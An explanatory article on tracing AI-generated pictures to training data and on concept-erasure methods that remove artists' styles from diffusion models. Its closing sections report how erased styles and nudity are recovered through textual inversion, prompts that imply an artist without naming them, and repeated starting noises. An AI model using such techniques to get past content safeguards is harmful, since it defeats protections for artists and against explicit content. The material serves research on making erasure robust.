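People usually trace a generated picture to its source by looking for the training image it most resembles. Dai and Gifford tested this by removing the lookalike and checking whether the picture changed. With small training sets it usually did, but with larger ones the lookalike was often no more influential than an image picked at random. For example, a model trained on 8,192 handwritten digits produced some digits that closely matched a training image, but removing that image made no visible difference. Many people write a 1 in much the same way, and the model had learned from all of their examples.

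Kaptur reports that the "false attribution rate", or how often the closest match is not the actual cause, rises towards 100% as training sets grow. The site advises artists to stop building cases on resemblance. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor quoted by MIT, likewise expects courts will need other ways to assess copying.

The advice is sound for ordinary subjects and common styles. A generated harbour at dusk that looks like one of the illustrator's drawings may be influenced no more by that drawing than by thousands of other pictures of harbours. But a high false attribution rate doesn't mean that some other artist was the real source. If removing any one source changes the picture only slightly, the source with the largest effect is hardly a better candidate than the lookalike. And if a picture reproduces an unusual composition down to the position of each boat, coincidence is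 very unlikely. Kaptur similarly argues that if a model's output is recognisably the *Mona Lisa*, the information must have come from the training data, even if no single file was necessary.

### Does this mean that nobody's work was used?

Some press reports drew a much broader conclusion from the experiments than Dai did. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* (2026) said that even if a picture looks exactly like an artist's work, removing that work from the training data would leave the picture the same. Dai's argument, as MIT quotes it, is that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, then "that piece of data didn't affect the output", and that if the same is true of every other piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

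This version still has a problem because a picture can be independent of every single artist in the training set and still depend on all of them together. Similarly, a proposal that passes by 100 votes to 10 would have passed without any one of its supporters, even though the supporters as a group decided the result. Dai accepts this in an interview with the artist Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, saying that if every artist withdrew, "obviously the model wouldn't exist".

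The ensembles are not suited to testing large joint removals. In the table above, removing both A and B means switching off models 1, 2 and 3, which also removes D, who did not ask to be removed. Removing A and F means switching off every model. In the preprint, Dai and Gifford list as a limitation that they did not remove combinations of sources. The later check with a constant share comes closer to testing a large removal, since the same share of a larger set contains more images. But the choice of images also matters, because removing an arbitrary 1% of a training set leaves about 99% of its ink-drawn harbours in place.

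In another study, removing similar images together did change the generated pictures. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, used a training set of about 100,000 images, large enough that Dai and Gifford would expect single images to matter very little. For each generated picture, such as a bus on a freeway, Wang and colleagues estimated which training images had influenced it most, deleted those images together, and trained a new model from scratch. After they deleted 500 images, about 0.4% of the set, the new model no longer produced the same picture from the same prompt and noise.

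*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) explains why tests on single images can miss such effects. Images in a group affect the model through shared features, so the effect of removing the whole group is generally not the sum of the effects of removing each image individually.

These results support a claim by artists as a group more than a claim by one artist. Wang and colleagues chose the 500 images for their influence on one picture, and the images presumably came from many photographers. If 500 illustrators have drawn harbours in ink, a generated picture of a harbour may depend heavily on their combined work but hardly at all on any one illustrator's.

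### Copies, parodies and followers

Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decays because large training sets are redundant. The features that shape a model's pictures occur in many training images, so when one source is removed, the others still supply them. Developers often delete duplicates from their training data to reduce memorisation. Kaptur notes that the redundancy explanation is a conjecture and that, oddly, it implies these deletions might make each remaining image matter more.

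Redundancy also makes it hard to say what "every work by an artist" includes. Yavuz asked Dai whether a model could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if a company removed everything Hockney ever made. Dai called such scenarios speculative, but said it could if traces of the painting remained in the data. Yavuz gives parodies and images that partly show the painting as examples. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) similarly suggests that a picture might still resemble a Picasso after all his work was removed. This is plausible because so many people have copied and parodied Picasso, but the model would have learned his style from those imitators rather than invented it independently.

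The illustrator has fewer imitators than Picasso, so a thorough removal is more likely to work. But the reposts and the former students' drawings may still be in the training set, and some captions may say "in the style of" the illustrator. Verma and colleagues selected images by name and style, so they would probably count a convincing imitation with such a caption among the illustrator's own works. A model learns much the same thing from that imitation as from an original.

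Memorised works are a particular problem for the argument that small effects mean independence. Dai and Gifford acknowledge, Kaptur reports, that commercial models still produce near-copies of training images, at a rate of roughly one in a million. If the model has memorised the drawing of fishing boats from hundreds of reposts by different shops, removing the illustrator's own files will not stop the model from reproducing it. Measured by the counterfactual radius, the output could then count as independent of the illustrator, even though it is visibly a copy.

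Dai and Gifford also suggest that a company could use their measure to filter pictures by generating many, calculating the radius of each and keeping only those below a chosen limit. Gifford told MIT that companies need to adopt such methods if they want to claim that their outputs don't derive from individual people's works. But unless the company searched for duplicates first, the copy of the fishing boats could pass the test.

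Dai and Gifford's largest training set had 162,770 images, while Kaptur puts commercial training sets at around a billion, about 6,000 times as many. In the preprint, Dai and Gifford extended their trend line to 100 million images and predicted changes that people would barely notice. If the trend continues that far, a typical picture from a commercial model depends even less on any one artist than their experiments suggest. But they have not tested this, and the trend describes averages, so it cannot rule out an unusual picture that depends heavily on one source.

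### Why both findings can be true

Verma and colleagues studied what happens when a user types an artist's name, while Dai and Gifford studied what a particular picture depends on. These two questions can have different answers for the same model and artist.

A large model asked for "a harbour at dusk" has learned from a vast number of harbours, so removing 300 of them will hardly change the picture. Removal matters more if the prompt includes the illustrator's name, because the model can have learned what the name means only from captions that contain it. Once those captions are gone, nothing in the training data links the name to fine hatching. The model can still draw a harbour and may still be capable of fine hatching, but the name no longer leads it to use that style. The captions with the name are in effect a small training set within a very large one, and Dai and Gifford also found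 that removing a source from a small training set changes the picture.

Their experiments with whole artists don't test this. The art models in the preprint took no prompts, so nobody could ask them for a Thomas Jones. The largest art collection also averaged only 24 works per artist, far below the thresholds that Verma and colleagues found. Those thresholds come from much larger models and may not apply here, but it is quite possible that the model never learned to imitate most of the 2,108 artists. MIT reports that decay also occurred in models that take text prompts. That is useful evidence about prompts made of common words, but a prompt that contains a rare name is a different case.

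To settle the question, researchers would have to prompt a model with an artist's name, remove everything by that artist from the training data, retrain, and repeat the prompts. Neither group has done this at the scale of Stable Diffusion. The best guess is that a thorough removal would stop a lesser-known artist's name from working in prompts, but would hardly change what the model generates for everyone else.

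### Models trained almost without art

Researchers have also tried removing nearly all art from a model's training data. In *Opt-In Art*, first circulated as *Art-Free Generative Models*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) built an image generator called Blank Canvas Diffusion. It has the same design as Stable Diffusion 1.4 but was trained on about 9 million photographs. They started with a collection of photographs, discarded those whose captions contained words such as "painting" or "cubism", and then used an image-recognition model to find and discard pictures that looked like art. They also replaced the usual text encoder, which had learned from pictures, with one that had learned only from text.

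To check the filtering, one of them looked through 10,000 of the remaining images. They found 71 with some kind of artwork, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, and no paintings. At that rate, the full set still contains about 65,000 images with some art. It could also contain several hundred paintings, since even if there were 900, a sample of 10,000 would include only about one. By comparison, Ren and colleagues estimate that a third of the images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain artwork.

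They then trained a separate LoRA for each of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings per artist, with an average of 22. When the prompt ended with an invented name for the style, the LoRA had to help the model predict the noise added to the paintings. When the prompt described the same scene without that name, the model's prediction had to stay the same as before training. This second requirement teaches the model to use the style only when the prompt names it. It also improved the imitation, raising the average style score from 0.14 to 0.29.

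Ren and colleagues asked 42 people to compare the results with reference works by each artist. In 76.2% of the comparisons, the participants thought Blank Canvas with the LoRA matched the style better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. That comparison favours the LoRA, which had just been trained on examples of the style. A more informative comparison added the same kind of LoRA to Stable Diffusion. The results were of about the same quality, although Stable Diffusion had already been trained on millions of artworks. Prior training on art did help another technique, which copies the style of a reference picture without further training. When that technique ran on Stable Diffusion, people preferred its results to those of Blank Canvas about two-thirds of the time.

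The experiments also support the distinction between a name and a style. Ren and colleagues used paintings by Van Gogh to try textual inversion, which searches for an invented word that stands for the style. It worked with Stable Diffusion but not with Blank Canvas. Blank Canvas had not learned Van Gogh's style from photographs in a form that a prompt could call up, but it had learned enough about shapes, colours and textures for a few paintings to supply the rest.

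*Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023) describes two ways to create painting styles with models trained only on natural images. In one, the software has to depict a photograph within the limits of an artistic medium, and the styles that work best are those from which the original image can still be reconstructed. This shows that a model can produce a painted look without training on paintings, but not that it would arrive at a particular living artist's style.

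Ren and colleagues also tested their method with a living artist, the painter Alan Kenny. With his permission, they trained a LoRA on 11 of his works and showed him the results. He thought the compositions were weak, but recognised his own way of shading landscapes and shapes. He said that if someone posted the pictures online, people would text him to say they had seen his work. He called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time".

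Removing the illustrator's work from the training data would therefore not stop someone from training a LoRA on a few drawings saved from the illustrator's website. Verma and colleagues note that their thresholds don't apply here, because they measured only what a model learns in its original training. Ren and colleagues see their method as a way to build generators that use only the work of consenting artists, but they warn that restricting the training data may not be enough to protect a style if it can be copied from a few images.

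## How do erasure methods take a style out of a finished model?

Retraining the image generator without the 300 drawings would probably stop the illustrator's name from working in prompts, but a company can't afford to do that for every artist who asks. Concept erasure instead edits the finished model to stop it from producing a named thing, such as an artist's style. The edit takes from under a minute to a few hours. Afterwards, ordinary prompts that name the artist largely stop producing the style, but the model often gets worse at other artists' styles, and users can sometimes get the erased style back.

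Most erasure methods need only the artist's name and the model's response to it, not the artist's drawings. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, point out that a model may have learned a style from a large and unknown part of its training data, so they did not try to simulate the removal of particular works. Concept erasure is therefore a form of output suppression, even when it changes the weights.

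### Steering away from a name

Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), reverses the guidance that makes pictures follow a prompt. It starts from the aim that a picture should become less likely the more strongly the original model connects it with the artist:

$$P_\theta(x) \;\propto\; \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here *x* is a picture, *c* is the artist's name, θ* stands for the original weights and θ for the edited ones. The number η sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, *P*(*c* | *x*) equals *P*(*x* | *c*) *P*(*c*) / *P*(*x*). Substituting this, taking logarithms and asking in which direction a small change to the picture raises its probability gives

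$$\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\left[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right]$$

*P*(*c*) drops out because it doesn't depend on the picture. A diffusion model's noise prediction is a rescaled estimate of exactly this kind of direction, so each term can be replaced by a prediction that the original model already knows how to make:

$$\text{target} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\right]$$

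The target is the prediction without the name, minus a multiple (η) of the difference that the name makes. Each prediction is a long list of numbers. If one of them is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the illustrator's name, the name adds 0.3. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and training moves the prediction for the name from 0.5 towards −0.1. Guidance then magnifies the change. If it multiplies the difference by five, the original model's result is 0.2 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.7, while the edited model's is 0.2 − 5 × 0.3 = −1.3, provided its prediction without a prompt has stayed at 0.2.

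The illustrator's name would have little effect on a model that had never seen it, so that model's prediction would stay close to 0.2. ESD pushes the prediction past that point, so the resulting model avoids the style instead of behaving as if it had never learned it.

Training takes 1,000 steps and uses no outside pictures. In each step, the software starts generating a picture from the artist's name and stops partway. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in the unfinished picture, once with the name and once without it. The software combines the two predictions into a target and adjusts the edited model's weights to bring its own prediction closer to that target.

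The effect depends on which weights the training can change. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, so it acts mainly when the prompt contains the artist's name. ESD-u changes the other layers and acts regardless of the prompt. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, parts of his style also disappeared from pictures in many other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-x for erasing artists' styles. After ESD-x, a prompt that omits the illustrator's name, such as "fine ink hatching, harbour at dusk", would probably produce much the same pictures as before.

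### Do people notice the difference?

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-x on the styles of Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng, and of the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*, all of which Stable Diffusion reportedly imitated. Their 13 participants each answered about 170 questions. Each question showed five real works and one other image, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the sixth image was by the same artist.

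| Further image | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion, prompted with the artist's name | 3.21 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Stable Diffusion with the artist's name as a negative prompt | 2.22 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 |
| ESD-x | 1.12 |

Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion steer the model away from specified content while it generates a picture, without changing its weights.

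Raters found the unedited model's imitations about as convincing as work by a human artist with a similar style. After ESD-x, the imitations were rated far below the similar artists' work and almost as low as the scale allows. This fits the arithmetic above, since a model trained to avoid a style should produce pictures that look less like it than a similar artist's work does. The study was small, and all its prompts named the artist, so it provides little evidence about prompts that describe a style instead.

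### Redirecting a name to ordinary painting

ESD moves the model away from a style without specifying what it should draw instead. In the same year, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, proposed choosing a replacement, which they call an anchor. For Van Gogh's paintings, the anchor is simply "painting". They proceed as follows:

1. They collect 200 prompts about paintings and generate 1,000 pictures from them with the original model.
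2. They make a second version of each prompt by adding "in the style of Van Gogh" or similar words.
3. They add noise to each picture and have the model predict it from both versions of the prompt.
4. They adjust the weights so that the prediction with Van Gogh's name matches the one without it.

If the model predicts 0.3 for "a painting of a harbour" and 0.5 when the prompt adds the illustrator's name, the target for the prompt with the name is 0.3. This is closer than ESD's −0.1 to what a model that didn't know the name would predict. The software also continues ordinary training on the plain prompts, so that the model's predictions for paintings in general don't drift while its predictions for the name change. The procedure takes about five minutes per concept.

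Kumari and colleagues tried it on Van Gogh, Monet, Salvador Dalí and the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski, and the edited models drew similar scenes without the distinctive styles. They also tried a cruder approach, raising the model's error on the unwanted concept, but this gradually turned the pictures to noise and did more damage to related concepts. The results here also depended on which weights they changed. When they changed only how the text encoder represents the name, the misspelling "Van Gough" still produced the style. Changing the cross-attention layers removed the style for the misspelling too.

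The same method can target a single memorised work, such as the drawing of fishing boats. Kumari and colleagues have a chatbot rephrase the caption in many ways, then check which versions still produce the memorised image. The versions that produce it most often become the prompts to change, and those that rarely produce it become the anchors. The software filters any remaining copies out of the new training pictures. A company could use this to stop the model from reproducing the fishing boats without removing the rest of the illustrator's style.

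### Calculating the edit with a formula

Fine-tuning can be avoided altogether. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new cross-attention weights directly, which takes less than a minute. Their method, UCE, edits the tables of weights that turn each encoded word into a key and a value. For each table, it looks for new weights *W* that minimise

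$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^* \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

*E* contains the encoded names to erase, and *c*ᵢ* is the replacement for each of them, for which Gandikota and colleagues use the word "art". *P* contains the names to protect. The left-hand sum is small when an erased name gives the same result as "art" used to give, and the right-hand sum is small when the protected names give the same results as before. Because everything is squared and *W* enters only by multiplication, the best weights follow from a formula:

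$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

A toy example shows why erasing one artist's style can damage another's. Suppose two numbers encode each name or word, and the table has only two weights, 5 and 1. The illustrator's name is (1, 0), so its value is 5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 5. The word "art" is (0, 1), so its value is 1. The name of another ink artist, whose captions use similar words, is (0.6, 0.8), so its value is 3.8.

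The smallest edit that gives the illustrator's name the value of "art" changes the weights to 1 and 1, but it also lowers the other artist's value from 3.8 to 1.4. If the company protects the other artist, the formula returns the weights 1 and 4. The illustrator's name then has the value 1 and the other artist keeps 3.8, but the value of "art", which was not protected, rises from 1 to 4. If "art" were protected too, no weights would satisfy all three conditions, and the formula could only return a compromise. Real encodings consist of hundreds of numbers, so an edit can accommodate many more names, but not an unlimited number.

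### Erasing many artists at once

Gandikota and colleagues tested this limit by erasing some of 1,000 artists and protecting the rest. They measured general picture quality with FID, which compares two sets of pictures as a whole and is lower when they are more alike. The original model scored 14.49 against real photographs. The score rose only slightly, to 15.09, after they erased 100 artists, but after 500 it reached 72.40 and the pictures no longer matched their prompts well. A company could therefore use UCE to handle a few dozen requests, but not thousands.

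*Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports erasing up to 1,000 artists by editing the text encoder instead, so that it encodes each artist's name as "art" before passing it to the image model. If the weights are public, a user can undo this by restoring the original text encoder.

MACE (2024), short for mass concept erasure, combines a formula with LoRAs, the small add-ons described earlier. According to *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), it first edits the cross-attention layers much as UCE does. It then trains a separate LoRA for each concept, which lowers the attention scores between the concept's words and the relevant parts of the picture. LoRAs that work separately can interfere with one another when added together, so MACE finally merges them all into the model with another formula that prevents this.

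*HyperErase* (2026) trains a second network that produces the erasing LoRAs. Combining several LoRAs badly weakened the erasure until the researchers corrected the LoRAs' sizes. With the correction, the results for artists came close to those of ESD applied to one concept at a time.

### A benchmark with three accuracies

Early papers mostly showed a few pictures from before and after the edit. Measuring the result is harder because software is bad at recognising artists. A classifier trained on WikiArt identified the right style for only 56.7% of the pictures that one version of Stable Diffusion generated. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) therefore built a benchmark from styles that are easy to tell apart. They used a commercial photo editor to render each of 400 photographs, covering 20 kinds of object, in 60 styles. After they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these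 images, a classifier recognised the style of 98% of the model's pictures.

For each style, they erase it, generate pictures from many prompts and calculate three percentages:

- **Target removed:** among pictures whose prompts ask for the erased style, the share that the classifier does not recognise as that style.
- **Other styles kept:** among pictures whose prompts ask for any other style, the share in the right style.
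- **Objects kept:** among pictures whose prompts ask for an object, the share that show the right one.

| Method | Target removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% |
| EraseDiff | 92.4% | 73.9% | 98.9% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| Concept ablation | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% |

EraseDiff erases the target under the constraint that the model keeps its other abilities. SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the target and replaces the target with a random concept.

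The first percentage can mislead on its own, because a model that draws nonsense also fails to draw the erased style. UCE removes the target as reliably as ESD, but afterwards the model gets more than half of the objects wrong. Concept ablation is the gentlest of the five and leaves the style recognisable in about four in ten pictures. Artists who only want the imitation to stop would choose ESD from this table, while a company that sells pictures in hundreds of styles might prefer SalUn.

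Zhang and colleagues also tried to erase combinations, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other subjects in Van Gogh's. ESD removed 91% of the combinations but kept the style for other objects in only 5% of cases. SalUn removed only 42% of the combinations but kept the style in 62% of cases. Neither method would let an illustrator block only harbour scenes in their style.

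Requests that arrive one after another are also difficult. In a test with six styles, UCE's average score for everything it should have kept fell from 81% to 29% after the second request. UCE can handle many names in a single calculation, so a company would do better to collect requests and process them together.

The styles behind these scores are photo-editor filters, which treat every photograph in the same way. A real artist's style also shows in the subjects and compositions the artist chooses, so the percentages are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how completely a method would erase the illustrator's style.

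### Damage to neighbouring styles

Tests on real painters show the same kind of damage. *GRACE* (2026) includes a test in which ESD erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It uses a score for how well pictures match the artist's name in their prompts:

| Prompts | Before | After erasing Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 28.4 | 21.9 |
| Picasso | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| Monet | 28.5 | 25.5 |
| Rembrandt | 28.8 | 26.7 |
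| General prompts | 26.7 | 26.4 |

The other painters' styles weakened 31% to 46% as much as Van Gogh's, although nobody had asked to remove them. Images from general prompts hardly changed, so a company that checked only those would miss the damage to other styles. In *ForceForget* (2026), four methods, including ESD and concept ablation, also visibly weakened Picasso's style when they erased Van Gogh's.

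Erasing a concept does more damage to other concepts when they closely resemble it. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested erasure on dog breeds, which a classifier can tell apart more reliably than it can tell painters apart. When MACE erased the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the breed disappeared completely, but only 43% of the pictures of other breeds remained recognisable. With ESD-x, 50% did, and about a quarter of the retrievers were still recognisable. Two illustrators who both draw harbours in ink may well be as similar as two breeds of retriever.

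The usual remedy is to list what the model should keep and train it on those things. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues found that this protects little beyond the list (*Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2026). They used SalUn to erase Van Gogh's style while retraining the model on 20 kinds of object. Sandwiches and butterflies came out well, but the styles "Ink Art" and "Artist Sketch" got worse, as did ordinary pictures of kitchens, because none of them was on the list.

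### Why a style is harder to isolate than an object

An object usually occupies a particular part of a picture, while a style affects the lines, texture and colour of everything in it. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, looked for the same difference inside the model. They moved a single cross-attention layer from a version of the model with one concept erased into the original, and measured how much of the erasure transferred. They repeated this for each of the 16 layers, with more than 70 object concepts and more than 70 style concepts.

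| Share of the erasure in | Artist styles | Objects | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most important layer | 20.9% | 26.2% | 72.4% |
| The top three layers | 48.4% | 53.9% | 83.6% |
| The top five layers | 65.8% | 70.0% | 89.3% |

Erasing a celebrity's face depends largely on one layer, but erasing a style requires changing many. Styles differ much less from objects in this respect, so this experiment alone doesn't show that styles are a special case.

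To measure the damage, they chose eight closely related concepts, eight moderately related ones and eight distant ones for each erased concept, and compared pictures of them from before and after the erasure. If closeness made no difference, each group would have a third of the damage. When the erased concept was an object, the close group had 39.4% and the distant group 29.4%. When it was a style, the shares were 34.5% and 32.5%, almost an even spread. A company can protect the concepts closely related to an object by listing them, but it would hardly know which concepts to list for a style.

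*Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* is about breaking the link between a name and a style, which is easy because the name has few other uses. It can therefore call artist styles a less challenging task that needs fewer changes to the weights without contradicting the previous paper, which is about removing the style itself. That is hard because the same lines and textures belong to many other pictures.

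Zhang, Zhang and Liu conclude that it is better not to edit the weights. Their system, CAPE, compares three prompts while the model is running: one with the artist and the requested scene, one with the artist and a different scene, and one with the scene and a different artist. It looks for patterns that the first two share and that the scene alone does not explain, then weakens them, especially in the regions where they are strongest. In a test on seven artists, CAPE changed texture and brushwork more than seven other methods did, and the requested objects remained recognisable 97.5% of the time. MACE and ESD-x did better on two broader measures of style. CAPE also worked when a prompt misspelled the artist's name or only described the brushwork, while a simple name filter failed in both cases. But the style remains in the weights, so CAPE can protect an artist only on a service whose operator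 keeps it switched on.

### Where the results stand in 2026

ESD, concept ablation, UCE and MACE remain the standard comparisons, but newer methods now do clearly better. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, September 2026) reported results for ten of the UnlearnCanvas styles. ACE, a 2025 method that applies the erasure to the model's predictions both with and without a prompt, removed the target style in 100% of pictures and kept 98% of other styles and 95% of objects. ESD's figures on the same ten styles were 95.5%, 81.3% and 85.0%. At least for prompts that name a style plainly, the trade-off between erasing it thoroughly and preserving other styles and objects has become much less severe.

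Formula-based methods have also improved. With UCE, erasing more means preserving less. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, instead calculate which weight changes would hardly affect the concepts to keep, and allow only those. In the toy example, this rules out the edit that hurt the other ink artist and gives the weights 1 and 4 directly. They tested it on harmful content. For artists, *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports that a related method typically worsened results for other styles by only a few percentage points.

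The method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) also takes into account the styles to keep. After it erased Van Gogh, the FID for Picasso, Monet, Caravaggio and Andy Warhol was between 2.4 and 8.6, compared with 90 to 95 for the three other painters in the ESD test in *GRACE*. The set-ups differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. However, most of these tests use famous painters and older versions of Stable Diffusion. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, *Empty SPACE* (2026) found that earlier formula-based methods either failed to erase a style or erased others along with it.

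A method that works well on average can still fail occasionally. Every picture starts from random noise, and Komaei Koma and colleagues found that the same prompt can bring back an erased concept with one starting noise but not with another. They tested four methods of erasing nudity, using 200 prompts with 20 starting noises each. Among prompts that had looked safe in a single trial, nudity came back in 4% to 25% of pictures, depending on the method.

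They attribute this to erasure methods drawing their starting noises at random during training. Many of these noises would not have produced the concept anyway, so training on them is wasted. Their remedy is to generate pictures from 20 starting noises at each step, have a classifier find the four in which the concept is clearest, and train on those. This cut the returns to between 0.5% and 10%. The gains on the ten styles were smaller. ESD's removal rate, for example, rose from 95.5% to 96.1%. They report the test with 20 starting noises only for nudity, so it is unclear how often a style would come back this way. An illustrator checking an edited model should still try each prompt many times.

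Newer image generators need different methods because many older methods depend on the design of early Stable Diffusion. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, found a narrow layer between the text encoder and the rest of the model in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity. They replace it with a module that does the same calculation but uses only a few of its many internal features for each word. They can then find the features that respond to an artist's name and disable them. Training the module takes little compute because it doesn't require running the whole image model. On FLUX, which has 12 billion weights, the method beat earlier ones by up to 21 percentage points in removing styles. Kumar and colleagues describe the change as permanent because it becomes part of the model, but anyone who downloaded the original FLUX still has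 the original layer.

Infinity is an autoregressive model, which builds a picture as a sequence of tokens, each depending on the earlier ones, much as a language model writes text. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) adapts ESD's target to other autoregressive models. Copying the target unchanged fails because, if the model generates one picture with the name and another without it, the two soon have little in common, and the difference between the predictions no longer isolates the effect of the name. Shakibania and colleagues therefore base both predictions on the same unfinished picture, and train on the whole sequence at once. In a model called Liquid, this reduced the rate of nudity on a difficult test from 91.6% to 3.2%, and in three models it almost eliminated brand symbols. They did not test artists' styles, so the evidence on styles in autoregressive models comes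 mainly from Kumar and colleagues' work on Infinity.

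## Why do erased styles leave traces?

Concept erasure works best when a prompt contains the artist's name. In 2023, Pham and colleagues tested whether erased styles could still be produced without it. They erased styles such as Van Gogh's, Thomas Kinkade's and Kelly McKernan's with each of the seven erasure methods they knew of for Stable Diffusion, including ESD, concept ablation and UCE. They made two sets of pictures with every edited model, one by typing the artist's name and the other by using textual inversion, which searches for an invented word that fits a few example pictures.

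Fifty people compared the results with real works by the artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the style was the same. Pictures made with the artist's name averaged 1.31. Those made with the invented word averaged 3.7, higher than the unedited model scored when prompted with the name. Invented words also brought back erased objects. A classifier recognised the erased object in 10% of pictures made with its name and 58% of those made with an invented word, compared with 78% for the unedited model.

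Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods act much like a filter on the prompt, even though most of them change the model's weights. An edit to the weights might have such a limited effect for several reasons.

### Training on the artist's name

Most erasure methods train the model on the artist's name in a few standard phrases. But the text encoder turns each wording into a different set of numbers, and many sets can lead to the same look. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, tested this by mixing random noise into the encoding of a prompt for a photo of a church. With a noise ratio of 0.3, "church" was still among a classifier's five best guesses for 91% of the pictures. At 0.5 the share was 54%, and at 0.8 it was 4%. Many encodings near that of the original phrase therefore also produce churches, and an edit trained only on the phrase may leave many of them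 unchanged.

Ordinary words can also reach that region. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) tested 11 erasure methods on the styles of Van Gogh, Monet, Hokusai and Greg Rutkowski. For most concepts, a language model wrote prompts that implied the target without naming it, and the researchers kept those that produced the target in the original model. After one method had erased Van Gogh, for example, a request for a painting of a starry night still produced an image in his style.

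A picture scores zero if software still detects the erased style. Otherwise its score, up to 1, reflects how well the rest of the picture matches what the original model would have drawn. These are the averages for seven of the methods:

| Method | Artist named | Artist implied |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Concept ablation | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| SalUn | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| UCE | 0.96 | 0.33 |
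| Receler | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| SDD | 0.94 | 0.58 |

The scores are averages rather than success rates, but they are low enough to suggest that many of the pictures scored zero. SDD damaged the model so badly that its score for general picture quality was also zero, so it only looks like the best method.

The test was small, with five pictures per prompt, and three of the four artists are among the most famous in history. Few phrases suggest the illustrator as clearly as "starry night" suggests Van Gogh. For a lesser-known artist, a prompt that describes the style is more likely to get past the erasure than a phrase associated with the artist.

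### Cutting the link but keeping the ability

A company could add more phrases to the training, but that may not be enough if the edit only changes how words affect the picture. The toy example used earlier to explain UCE shows why. The weights were 5 and 1, and the illustrator's name, encoded as (1, 0), had the value 5. Suppose later parts of the model turn a value of 5 into fine hatching. The edit that protected the other ink artist changed the weights to 1 and 4, so the illustrator's name now has the value 1 and no longer produces hatching. But a different encoding, (1, 1), now has the value 1 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 5, and the later parts of the model still turn that into hatching because the edit didn't change them.

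Pham and colleagues took the invented word that produced Van Gogh's style in an edited model and used it in the original Stable Diffusion, where it produced his style too. If the edit had changed how the model draws his brushwork, a word fitted to the edited model should have had little effect in the original. The result suggests that the two models draw the style in much the same way and differ mainly in which words lead to it.

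### Features shared with other artists

The illustrator's hatching also appears in engravings and comic books, so a company can't remove it completely without making the model worse at producing those. A face, by contrast, belongs to one person. This difference may be why styles scored lowest in Fuchi and Takagi's test. For prompts that only implied the target, the average score across all 11 methods was 0.60 for celebrities, 0.58 for copyrighted characters and logos, 0.45 for objects and 0.29 for styles.

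Some of what survives an erasure is therefore not a trace of the artist. A model retrained without the 300 drawings would also produce ink hatching if a user described it. The edited model retains a trace only if its images come closer to the illustrator's style than the retrained model's would.

Shared features also make it risky to train on a wider range of prompts. When the model draws something from a name, it adds other things that usually appear with it. Pham, Truong and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama, whose pictures often include a business suit or an American flag. Training that pushes the whole picture towards a neutral replacement can also suppress the suit and the flag, and in the illustrator's case it could suppress fishing boats.

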